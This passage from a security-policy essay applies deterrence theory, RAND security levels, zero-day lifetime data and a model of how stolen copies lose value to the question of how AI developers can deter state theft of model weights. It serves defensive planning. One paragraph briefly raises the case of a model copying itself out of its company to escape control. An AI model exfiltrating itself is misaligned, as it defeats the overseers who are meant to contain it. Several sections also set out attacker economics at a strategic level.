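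Military strategists had already studied why an enemy might choose not to attack. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, tried to combine deterrence and defense in a single theory. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, trace the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial to that book. Punishment threatens the aggressor with losses far greater than anything it could win, while denial persuades the aggressor that its attack will fail.

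In the rule, denial mainly lowers p and punishment raises L. A developer can do a lot by itself about p, C and q, but much less about L. It can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats, so punishing a state for theft is largely a job for governments. Denial and punishment aren't perfectly distinct. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) argues that costs matter in denial too, and proposes to separate the two strategies by whether the defender's means are offensive and whether the defender would use them before or after the unwanted act. By that test, securing a data centre so that theft becomes three times as expensive still counts as denial.

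Denial has an advantage over punishment here, because forces that fail to deter an attack can still fight it off. When a threat of punishment fails, the victim has already suffered the attack. Zilincik and Sweijs give the example of the border between India and China, where India had put troops in the mountains to deny China any gains. The troops did not deter an attack in September 1967, but the Chinese army made no inroads and withdrew. A developer facing the attacker with a V of 10,000 is in a similar position, except that it cannot retrieve a copied file the way an army can push back an invader.

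In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye, an American scholar of international relations, applied these ideas to hacking. He warned that analogies with nuclear weapons are misleading, because nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention and no state expects to prevent every cyberattack. He also argued that denial, unlike punishment, can work even when the victim can't tell who attacked, because a strong defence hinders attackers whether or not they are identified.

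In a later column, The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye wrote that denial plays a larger role in deterring non-state attackers than in deterring major states. In the text that Annabaa (2019) republished, he added that major intelligence agencies will probably get through most defences given time and effort, but that effective defence and the threat of punishment together "can influence their calculations of costs and benefits." So Nye accepts something close to the first premise of the impossibility argument but rejects its conclusion.

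His contrast with nuclear weapons fits weights less well than it fits ordinary hacking. A country can tolerate many small intrusions because each does limited damage, but a single successful theft of weights gives the thief the whole model permanently. That makes weights more like the nuclear case, where one failure is too many. But developers keep producing new models, so a defence that protects half of them from theft is still useful unless the first theft is already a catastrophe.

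### Comparing real options

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", in which economists compared an existing institution with an ideal, found a gap and concluded that the institution was inefficient. He wanted them to compare it with other arrangements that could actually exist, each with its own flaws. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his argument at length. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticising his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow.

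The impossibility argument has the same flaw when imperfect security is judged worthless by comparison with perfect security, which the developer can't choose. The developer's actual options are weak security, stronger security that a determined state might still beat, open release, or not training the model. In the invented example, stronger security is far from perfect but still keeps out an attacker who would have got past weak security.

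Demsetz's criticism also applies to advocates of security. Someone who compares the harms of an open model with a closed model that never leaks is also comparing a real option with an ideal one. Demsetz named three fallacies of the nirvana approach: the grass is always greener elsewhere, there is such a thing as a free lunch, and people could be different. Security planners can easily commit the last two, by treating protection as free or by assuming that researchers will put up with rules that real researchers evade. Brundage observes that employees get annoyed even when asked to use a company phone or a second login step.

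Demsetz's point implies that imperfect security isn't necessarily useless, but security may still not be better than the real alternatives. Comparing the options requires evidence about what each would bring.

### Why thieves value the same weights differently

V depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Developing a closed frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a thief may be unable to get nearly that much value from the files. Banerjee's list of motives shows how widely V can vary between attackers.

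A thief who sells access to the stolen model would probably make little. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer AI chips and would serve fewer customers. Selling access to an unreleased model is more promising, but Banerjee expects the developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. The thief could instead sell the files to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee doubts that price would hold up, partly because free open models may be only a couple of months behind, in which case the buyer would be paying only for that lead.

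He also thinks a rival would learn little from the weights alone about how to build the next model, beyond the architecture. An exception would be a model trained partly on the company's internal documents, since the thief could ask it about the company's methods. A commenter on the post doubted that this would work with current models.

Banerjee sees more value in a model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own work by the same factor and perhaps overtake the leader. The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, but it shows how a state might reach a V far above the training cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly says that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage." An advantage of years seems high if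 the thief's own developers are only months behind. It is more plausible for a state that lacks the chips to train a comparable model, though such a state would also have fewer chips to run a stolen one.

Other thieves want to misuse the model. Someone planning mass surveillance or a biological attack would remove the safeguards and keep the model private. The stolen model's value to a state depends on how much better it is at that task than the state's own model, while its value to a terrorist group may not be measurable in money.

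A hacker who believes AI should be open might also steal a model to publish it. His reward isn't money, and publication reveals the theft, so a high chance of discovery won't deter him unless discovery would also identify him. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do this because public knowledge of the theft would hurt them diplomatically. If the developer had trained the model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase, it could confirm that the published model was its own. The same test would expose a thief who sold public access. Quiet uses of a stolen model are therefore safer for the thief than profitable ones, and q depends partly on what the thief does after stealing the files.

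Banerjee's strangest case is a model that copies itself out of the company to escape control. The rule is of little use there because the model is already inside the company and has no staff to pay or diplomatic relations to lose. Nobody knows how to estimate what escape would be worth to it, either.

An attacker with a low V can still be a threat. Suppose a gang hopes to sell the weights for $100 million, spends $1 million on the attempt, forgoes $1 million from other crime, and runs a 30 percent risk of an exposure that would cost it $20 million. Its expected cost is $8 million, so the theft is worth trying if the chance of success is above 8 percent. The gang values the weights at a twentieth of what the first attacker in the table did, but its costs are also much lower. To deter it, the developer mainly has to keep p very low, which is easier against a gang than against an intelligence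 service.

V also measures only the thief's gain, not the public's loss. A hacker who publishes a stolen model earns nothing but gives it to everyone who can run it. A developer deciding which attackers to worry about needs to estimate both the gain and the loss.

### Objections to the rule

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody outside the attacking agency knows the numbers. There is no confirmed public case of weight theft from which to estimate p or q, and states don't disclose V. RAND's feasibility scores can't be used directly as p, because RAND asked its experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to use each technique given the costs and risks. A low score could mean that attackers can't use a technique or that they would choose not to. Using the scores as p and then subtracting C and qL would therefore count those costs and risks twice.

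Even without numbers, the rule shows that a lower p or a higher C always makes an attack less attractive, but not whether a particular improvement will cross an attacker's threshold. A developer that doesn't know V should therefore consider how likely the improvement is to deter someone. Raising the break-even value from 917 to 3,833 deters any capable thief whose V lies between those figures, and the more potential thieves there are, the more likely it is that there is at least one.

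Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates of p and q, which may be wrong. A hidden alarm can catch a thief but can't deter one who doesn't know about it. Zilincik and Sweijs note that armed forces can use exercises and demonstrations to advertise their ability to deny an attacker success. A developer could likewise publish the results of outside attempts to break in, though the details might help the next attacker. Publicity can also weaken deterrence. The December 2026 reports about OpenAI and Anthropic gave any agency that read them reason to raise its estimate of p.

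A second objection is that states don't decide like firms. A firm eventually has to stop a project that loses money, but an intelligence agency loses whatever part of its budget it doesn't spend, and the minister who orders an operation may not suffer the consequences if it is exposed. A government that believes its survival depends on AI may order the theft regardless of cost. Schaub writes that how adversaries form their expectations is a subject of "wide and varied speculation", which is a good reason not to treat the rule as a prediction.

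Zilincik and Sweijs go further and argue that denial works largely through emotions such as despondency, resignation and fear. On their account, an agency might give up on a target after repeated failures because its officers become discouraged, without anyone recalculating the odds. Their article is conceptual and doesn't test whether this happens.

This objection is strong against the exact numbers but weaker against the general idea. An agency that never assigns dollar values still has a limited number of teams and must choose among targets. A defence that makes one AI company a slower and riskier target will tend to move it down the agency's list. The exception is a leader who puts one model at the top of the list regardless of delay or risk. In the rule, V is then so large that no realistic C or L outweighs it, and the developer has only whatever protection a low p provides.

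The last objection is that V may outgrow any defence. In 2025, Brundage expected training runs to soon cost more than the billion dollars reportedly spent on Stuxnet, if they didn't already. If a more capable model is worth more to a thief, a defence that deters theft today may not deter it for long. In the invented example, stronger security deters the attacker with a V of 2,000. If V doubles in a year and the security stays the same, the attacker's result becomes +50 and the theft is worthwhile again. To keep up, the developer would have to halve p or double the attacker's total costs every time V doubles.

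Good security might itself raise V. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, points out that losing a race to build general AI matters less to a country that can steal the winner's model soon afterwards. If the weights are secure, the loser stays behind for longer, so each side has more reason to race. The post presents this as a possible effect, not a likely one. By the same reasoning, the country that falls behind also has more reason to attempt a difficult theft, although the better security lowers its chance of success.

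Growth in V seriously weakens deterrence but is less of a problem for prevention. Most of the costs in the rule are fixed, so they matter less as the prize grows, whereas p multiplies the whole prize. To deter the attacker with a V of 10,000 by expense alone, the developer would have to raise the outlay from 150 to 2,000, twice the most that RAND allows for any operation on its scale. Cutting p from 0.3 to just under 0.12 would also deter the attacker. If V grew so large that the attacker tried anyway, an attack with a 12 percent chance of success would still usually fail.

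## What a top-tier operation uses up

In the decision rule, an attacker gives up other work to mount an operation, and may lose tools, access or diplomatic standing if someone discovers it. States keep the size of these losses secret, but public evidence on budgets, hacking tools and previously exposed operations gives a rough idea of which ones would matter to a powerful state.

### How many operations a state can run

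RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. It reserved OC5 for the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, but did not give a number.

RAND gathered a few public figures on the scale of state cyber operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents reported by the Washington Post, and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. In 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

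None of these figures is a direct count of OC5 operations, and the total of 231 is old and may leave out much routine digital spying. RAND allows $1 billion for an OC5 operation. Spread over four years, that is $250 million a year, or about 7 percent of the Pentagon's 2020 allocation for cyber operations but between a third and two-thirds of North Korea's entire cyber spending. Judging by money alone, the United States could run several such operations at once, while North Korea would struggle to run one.

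Staff numbers are a poorer guide. An OC5 operation takes about 1,000 people, less than 1 percent of China's reported 175,000. But RAND's definition requires people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and most of the 175,000 presumably don't have it.

How much this scarcity protects an AI company depends on the company's security level. A state can attack a company at SL3 with an OC4 operation, so the company escapes attention only if it falls outside the state's top hundred or so targets. SL4 would likely stop most OC4 operations, so the state would need an OC5 operation to have a good chance of success, and the company would have to be among its top handful of targets. Moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds and also makes the state use one of its few OC5 operations. Reviewers reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3,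 so neither company is yet protected by the scarcity of OC5 operations.

Even against SL4, the state could try ten OC4 operations before resorting to an OC5 operation. The ten would cost at most $100 million in total, and one might get through.

The other work a team gives up to run an operation may matter more to a state than the money it spends. A government can double a budget in a year, but doubling its supply of experienced officers or well-placed agents takes longer.

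A state gives up less by assigning its best teams to steal weights if it already treats AI as a military priority, because the theft is then part of their job. It also gives up less in a quiet year than in a crisis. A developer can't observe either condition, so it can't safely assume that those teams are busy with other targets.

### What Stuxnet cost

The best-known operation that looks like OC5 is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. There is little evidence for the billion-dollar figure often given as its cost. Cluley puts the figure in his headline as a question in *Stuxnet*, a blog post about a Dutch press report.

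In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and international security, estimates that Stuxnet cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, though she gives no total in dollars. Skilled labour accounted for most of the expense on both sides. The attackers needed both hackers and nuclear engineers who understood how centrifuges fail. Much of the information they needed about the plant was probably not on any computer, so they also needed human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks. Slayton estimates that the attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months.

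Slayton also concludes that both sides thought the stakes far exceeded their costs. The attackers were willing to spend a great deal for a short delay because they cared so much about preventing an Iranian bomb. A state that cared as much about stealing a frontier model might be equally willing.

Stealing weights from an ordinary company would probably cost less than Stuxnet did. Stuxnet had to damage machinery, while a thief only has to copy a file. Slayton contrasts such physical effects with breaking into information systems, which attackers can do fairly cheaply. Stuxnet is a closer comparison for a developer at SL5, which would keep its stored weights on an isolated network and supervise everyone with access. A state would probably need people on the ground to steal those weights, as it did for Stuxnet.

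### Tools the state already owns

RAND points out that states reuse their tools, which is a serious objection to the cost-raising argument. Once a state has paid to find a flaw in widely used software, using the flaw against one more company may require little beyond the operators' time. The same is true of taps on communications networks and other access that the state has built up over decades.

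RAND's most extreme example is a break in the encryption or login systems that many organisations share. Only a few states could achieve one, at great expense, but RAND thinks a state that did could in some cases easily use it 10,000 times a year. If it cost $200 million to develop, a year of use at that rate would bring the average cost down to $20,000 per target.

If this objection is right, C in the decision rule is small for the attackers who are hardest to stop. A developer that says a break-in would cost $100 million may be counting money that the state has already spent.

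The objection is weaker where the attacker has to build something for one target. RAND distinguishes flaws in common software, which an attacker can use in many operations, from flaws in a particular target's own systems. A spy who spends three years getting a job near the weights also serves only one operation. At SL4, RAND calls for specialised hardware on all external interfaces to the weights, and a state is unlikely to have a tool ready for equipment that only one company uses. But RAND advises companies at SL1 to rely on existing products, because security they design themselves is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones.

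The usual reply to the reuse objection is that each use of a tool puts it at risk. RAND agrees that a state would have to ration even a break in encryption, because every use increases the chance that somebody notices. If each use has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing a tool, the chance of exposure over 50 uses is 64 percent. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* recounts an accusation from the documentary *Zero Days* that Israel exposed Stuxnet this way, by using it so aggressively that the Iranians could hardly fail to notice.

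The reply is sound in principle, but its strength depends on the numbers. If a state could use a tool 10,000 times a year, the risk each time must be far below 2 percent. RAND also describes an iMessage exploit, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, that for years let all of the company's clients take over iPhones without the owners knowing.

A state attacker can avoid much of the cost of developing a tool or much of the risk to its other operations, but it will find it hard to avoid both. Reusing a tool that opens many targets adds little expense, but if the tool is exposed, the state loses access to all of them. Exposure of a tool built for a single company does little harm to the state's other work, but the state pays the full development cost for one operation.

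### How long a secret flaw lasts

A state that keeps a zero-day in reserve may lose it before using it, because someone else may find the same flaw and report it. An earlier RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), measured how often this happens, using records of more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of such flaws) from 2002 to 2016. More than half were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

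The exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years after a researcher first found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a typical year, less than 1 percent in a typical 90 days, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart checked whether features such as the platform or whether the source code was public predicted how long an exploit would last, and found no statistically significant predictors. Flaws bought from third parties survived for only 1.4 years on average, which favours states that can find their own.

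Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset behind these figures is small and may be unusual. It also objects that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry about hostile agencies finding the same flaws in secret. That objection is fair in the debate over stockpiles but matters less here, because public disclosure is what usually leads to a patch. An agency can keep using a flaw that a rival has found and kept secret. A more serious problem is that the headline figures don't separate used exploits from unused ones, so they can't show how much use shortens an exploit's life.

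The study also suggests that a lost exploit is fairly easy to replace. Once researchers had found an exploitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write working code for it. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. In 2024 RAND reported market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. It also noted that China requires people who find flaws to tell the state before telling the company whose product has them, which gives the government a steady supply of them.

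A state can replace a tool that is exposed, so its loss is limited to roughly the cost of a new one, plus whatever it misses while it is without one. A $2.5 million flaw would be a trivial loss in a billion-dollar operation. An exposed flaw also keeps some value, because many organisations are slow to install patches. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 using flaws that had been identified by 2012.

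Agents and network access are harder to replace than zero-days. An agent inside a company or a hidden foothold in its network may have taken years to establish, and the state can't buy another on the market. If an operation is exposed, losing these is probably a bigger setback for a top-tier state than losing any zero-day.

### When to risk a tool

A state with a valuable tool can use it now or save it for a better occasion. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple mathematical model of this choice. The tool in their model can be a set of zero-days, an insider or a mixture of both. The best time to use it depends on

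- Stealth, S: the chance that the tool will still work next year if the attacker uses it now,
- Persistence, P: the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now,
- Stakes, s: what the attacker would gain by using it now.

The attacker knows today's stakes. It also knows how often larger or smaller stakes tend to arise, but not when they will.

Suppose the attacker uses the tool whenever the stakes reach some threshold. This happens in a fraction f of years and brings an average gain of G. Let R be what the tool is worth to its owner, and let w be the value today of a dollar next year, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. In a year when the stakes are high enough, the owner gains G and has a chance S of keeping the tool. In any other year it gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping it. So

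R = f(G + wSR) + (1 − f)wPR

Solving for R gives

R = fG / [1 − wP + fw(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes R as large as possible. To see what this means for a single decision, compare using the tool today, which is worth s + wSR, with saving it, which is worth wPR. Using it is better when

s > w(P − S)R

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the tool. P − S is the extra chance of losing it, and wR is the present value of having it next year. In the decision rule, this loss is part of qL, the expected loss from exposure.

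Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with the roll of a die, so that stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely. They also argue that the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones, and represent this with stakes that double from 1 to 32. The table applies their formula to a tool that would last indefinitely if unused (P = 1) and shows the lowest stakes at which the attacker should use it.

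| Stealth | Stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | Stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 32 |

An attacker who expects to keep a tool after using it has reason to use it for smaller gains. With doubling stakes and a stealth of 0.9, the attacker acts in half of all years and so waits two years on average. If stealth falls to 0.1, the attacker acts only for the largest prize and waits six years on average.

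Axelrod and Iliev note that the same tool is less stealthy against a well-protected target. Better monitoring therefore increases an attacker's expected loss from using a tool against an AI company, even when the attack would succeed. Suppose a tool with a persistence of 1 has a 90 percent chance of surviving its use against a careless ministry, but only a 30 percent chance against a watchful AI company. The expected loss from using it is 0.09R against the ministry and 0.63R against the company, so the company's secrets must be worth seven times as much to justify the risk.

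For a very valuable target, even that may not matter. If a frontier model is the prize worth 32, the attacker should go ahead in every row of the table. Monitoring may still protect less valuable targets, such as last year's model or the company's email, but the attacker will accept losing its tool to get the best model. The loss is also easier to accept than it would be for a spy reading a minister's messages, who needs lasting access. The thief keeps the copied weights and needs access again only to steal the next model.

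A company that has seen few serious attacks therefore has only weak evidence that it is safe. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability by the attacks seen when the stakes are low or moderate, because attackers may be saving their best tools. A state with a hidden foothold in an AI company might leave it alone for years, then use it when the company finished an important model.

The developer can make such waiting riskier by hunting for flaws and regularly rebuilding its systems, both of which lower the tool's persistence. In the model, the attacker then has less reason to save its tool and should use it when less is at stake. The attack could come sooner, but the attacker might also take a less valuable AI model or have no tool left when a better model arrives. AI that finds flaws easily would also give attackers less reason to wait.

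Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with several real cases, which fit it only loosely. They reasoned that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days. It was also designed to be stealthy, going undetected for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, all three factors favour prompt use, which is apparently what happened. China's decision to cut off rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan, did not fit the model. It led importing countries to develop other supplies, and Axelrod and Iliev thought China had used this economic weapon too early. These cases are a weak test of the model because Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the event and treated the case that didn't fit as a mistake by China.

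In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin proposed a rival model that they say has fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Another weakness of Axelrod and Iliev's formula is that it treats a tool as irreplaceable. A state with 50 zero-days can lose one and carry on, so it should take more risks than the formula implies.

### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found spyware on its employees' iPhones. RAND counts four zero-days in the operation, which became known as Triangulation. Kaspersky made it public in 2023, and Apple patched the flaws. After that, the same method would fail against anyone who had installed the updates, including any other targets.

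The attackers have never said what the tools cost, but at the top of RAND's price range, four zero-days would cost $10 million. That is as much as RAND allows for an entire OC4 operation, but only 1 percent of the maximum for OC5. Losing these flaws would therefore seriously set back a routine operation but be a minor expense in a top-priority one. Market prices also exclude the value of the intelligence that the attackers could no longer collect, which may have been worth much more to them than the flaws.

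Kaspersky was also an unusually risky target, because its business is finding malicious software. The attackers presumably thought its secrets were worth that risk. A company with less expertise might never have noticed the spyware, and the attackers could have kept using all four flaws.

### Whether the victim notices

An attacker avoids the losses that exposure would bring if the operation is never discovered. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, while copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second takes 23 days. A victim that notices the attack after 312 days will be too late to save the weights, but it can still expose the tools.

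RAND's SL1 and SL2 rely mainly on logs for detection. SL3 adds automatic searches for unusual activity, frequent checks for intruders, and honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has a reason to touch. SL4 protects the monitoring logs in hardware, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase evidence.

The threat of exposure therefore deters an attacker much less at a company with SL2 security than at one with SL4, so the argument from burned access is weakest where security is poorest. Even when an attack is detected, the zero-day it used may not be burned. The victim has to identify the flaw and tell the vendor, and an attacker that deletes its tools after copying the weights may leave too little evidence to identify it.

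Companies also have to detect spies among their applicants and employees. According to Constantin, Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies to look for threats among its employees. In a filing with the US securities regulator, the company said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It has evidently caught some of them, but it can't know how many it has missed. A state loses much more when a company discovers an agent who has worked near the weights for years than when it rejects a false applicant. The long-serving agent has also had plenty of time to learn how the company looks for spies.

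### Whether exposure has deterred states

A victim can expose a hacking tool and make it unusable without knowing who was using it. Punishing the attacker is harder, because someone has to identify the state responsible and the victim's government has to be willing to act. The historical record gives little reason to expect the threat of punishment to deter a major power.

In *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (2022), Hodgson, Shokh and Balk examined three Russian and two Chinese espionage campaigns against US government networks, from the late 1990s to the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management. They concluded that for countries like Russia and China, the benefits of such spying still outweigh any repercussions they perceive. The lack of an American response appears to have emboldened both countries to continue and expand their spying.

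American officials held back because they regarded digital espionage as normal behaviour between states and didn't want to set limits that would constrain their own agencies, which do it too. They also considered the loss of secrets less acutely damaging than a destructive attack. As a result, they chose from a narrow set of responses and often decided they could do little except improve their defences.

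Axelrod and Iliev describe a similar pattern in the Chinese army's spying on foreign companies. Victims often discovered it, and the publicity caused hostility towards China. In 2013 President Obama's national security adviser said that resolving cyber security issues would be "key to the future" of relations between the two countries. China denied responsibility, and the spying continued. Axelrod and Iliev say it persisted partly because the targets were poorly defended. Many had not even patched known flaws. If so, ordinary maintenance might have reduced the spying more than public accusations did.

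This evidence is biased because all five campaigns in the study by Hodgson and colleagues went ahead, and the study couldn't include operations that states cancelled for fear of exposure. The American responses were also weak, so they don't show what a strong one would achieve. And the cases end in 2015, the year China and the United States agreed not to support hacking for commercial gain, so they can't show what effect that agreement had. But a developer deciding how much to spend on security can't rely on a stronger response that its government hasn't yet shown it is willing to make.

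Washington might respond more harshly to the theft of a frontier model than it did to the theft of personnel files, because it could see the theft as a loss of military advantage. No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so there is no case to judge by. The threat of retaliation might also work better against an American ally, which would risk losing access to shared intelligence and weapons, than against a rival already under sanctions and export controls.

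Hodgson and colleagues recommend more diplomacy with allies and more active hunting for intruders on government networks. They also want the United States to use more deception, so that spies get less from what they steal. An AI company could do the same by storing a convincing but useless set of weights where an intruder is likely to look. The thief would discover the trick when he ran the model, but a company monitoring the decoy would have known about him from the moment he copied it.

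## What delay is worth

A thief who copies a model gets the version that exists on that day. A few months later, the developer has a better one. So a defence that slows the thief down without preventing the theft leaves the thief with an older model. How much that helps depends on how quickly models lose their value and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

### A copy that loses half its value every h months

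Suppose a model is worth V to a thief on the day the developer finishes training it, and that this value halves every h months. A thief who gets the model d months late then gets

V × 2^(−d/h)

If h is six months, a three-month delay leaves the thief with 71 percent of the value, and a six-month delay leaves 50 percent. The table shows how much these percentages depend on h.

| Delay | Value left if h = 3 | Value left if h = 6 | Value left if h = 12 |
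|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 6% | 25% |

The same formula applies if the thief benefits gradually. If the model yields a monthly benefit that halves every h months, the benefits from month d onwards add up to 2^(−d/h) of the total. With h = 6, half of the total benefit comes in the first six months.

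In the invented example of the decision rule, theft was worthwhile against weak security for any attacker who valued the weights above about 917. With h = 6 again, a delay of just under seven months would reduce the weights' value below that threshold for the attacker with a V of 2,000. For the attacker with a V of 10,000, it would take almost 21 months. Delay alone can therefore deter a thief, but a thief who badly wants the model would be deterred only by the prospect of a very long delay.

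### How quickly models age

Six months is an assumption. No published figure measures how quickly a stolen model loses its value to a thief, but several figures for related quantities suggest a range.

A stolen model gives its holder no advantage once anyone can download one as good, so how long the advantage lasts depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, that lag has been about six months for several years. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

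Other measurements differ. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across a broad index of abilities in early 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

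If open models catch up after six months, a thief who gets the model six months late gains nothing over a free download, but the formula with a half-life of six months (h = 6) still gives the stolen model half its value. For a model already on sale, h = 6 therefore overstates the thief's gain. For an unreleased model it may not, because these studies measure the lag from release, and the developer may have had the model for months before that.

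The speed at which frontier models improve is another guide to what delay is worth. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A stolen model does not improve, so after 3.6 months its horizon is half that of the newest models. If its value fell in proportion, a six-month delay would leave only 31 percent of it.

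The doubling time seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. It is much more doubtful that value falls in step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty, so there is no reason to expect equal steps in value. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such trends predict. If he is right, models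 age more slowly than the benchmarks suggest and h should be longer.

Prices give a similar figure to METR's. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every 3.2 months. The cost falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32 percent a quarter two years later, so the halving time lengthens from about two months to more than five. If the value of a stolen copy followed the same curve, the first months of delay would remove even more of that value than the formula gives. But falling prices matter mainly to a thief who could buy the same ability legally, and little to a state that wants a model nobody will sell it.

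A value of h = 6 looks reasonable for a thief who wants the model in order to be ahead of others, but it poorly describes one who needs only a fixed level of ability. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen this year could help just as much in two years. By then, the thief's advantage over people with free models would have shrunk, but the delay would have reduced the danger to the public only if vaccines, screening or policing had improved.

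### Turning file size into time

A limit on outgoing data, like the one in Brundage's plan, delays the theft of a model in proportion to its size. A 2-terabyte model takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy out at 1 gigabyte a day, and 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day.

The table combines this arithmetic with the halving formula (h = 6). Its last column adds an invented 1 percent chance each day that the defender notices the transfer.

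| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Value left at the end | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | under 0.1% | almost zero |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 47% | 13% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 93% | 82% |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 2 days | 99% | 98% |

Ageing substantially reduces a stolen model's value only under the strictest transfer limits. A thief who needs 20 days loses hardly any of that value, so a limit of 100 gigabytes a day is useful mainly because it gives the defender 20 days to notice the theft. At 10 gigabytes a day, the chance of being caught still reduces the thief's expected gain more than ageing does.

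The strictest limits are practical only for some models. Suppose a typical customer receives 5,000 words a day, about 30 kilobytes. One gigabyte a day would be enough for about 33,000 customers, and 100 gigabytes for about 3.3 million. A company could run a model for its own researchers under the one-gigabyte limit, but a popular chatbot would need far more than 100 gigabytes, especially if it also produced images or speech.

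The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes such a limit one of its central measures. The weights would stay in isolated networks, and hardware would restrict the flow of data out, so that the limit would hold even if every other defence failed and nobody noticed the attempt. The draft gives no number, so each organisation would set its own limit, based on the size of its model and the threats it expects, to make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales." Thiergart and colleagues say their main assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, they say the organisation needs other controls. They also suggest ways to keep the outputs small, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the isolated network.

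*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that compression can shorten all these transfer times, so a developer shouldn't assume that a thief has to move the model's full stored size. A limit on network traffic also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

### Why a slow theft can still succeed

The ageing of the copy costs the thief something even if nobody notices the theft. To stop the theft, somebody has to notice it and act before it is complete. Winn Schwartau, an American writer on security, made this the basis of his 1999 book *Time Based Security*. His rule is that a defence works if

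P > D + R

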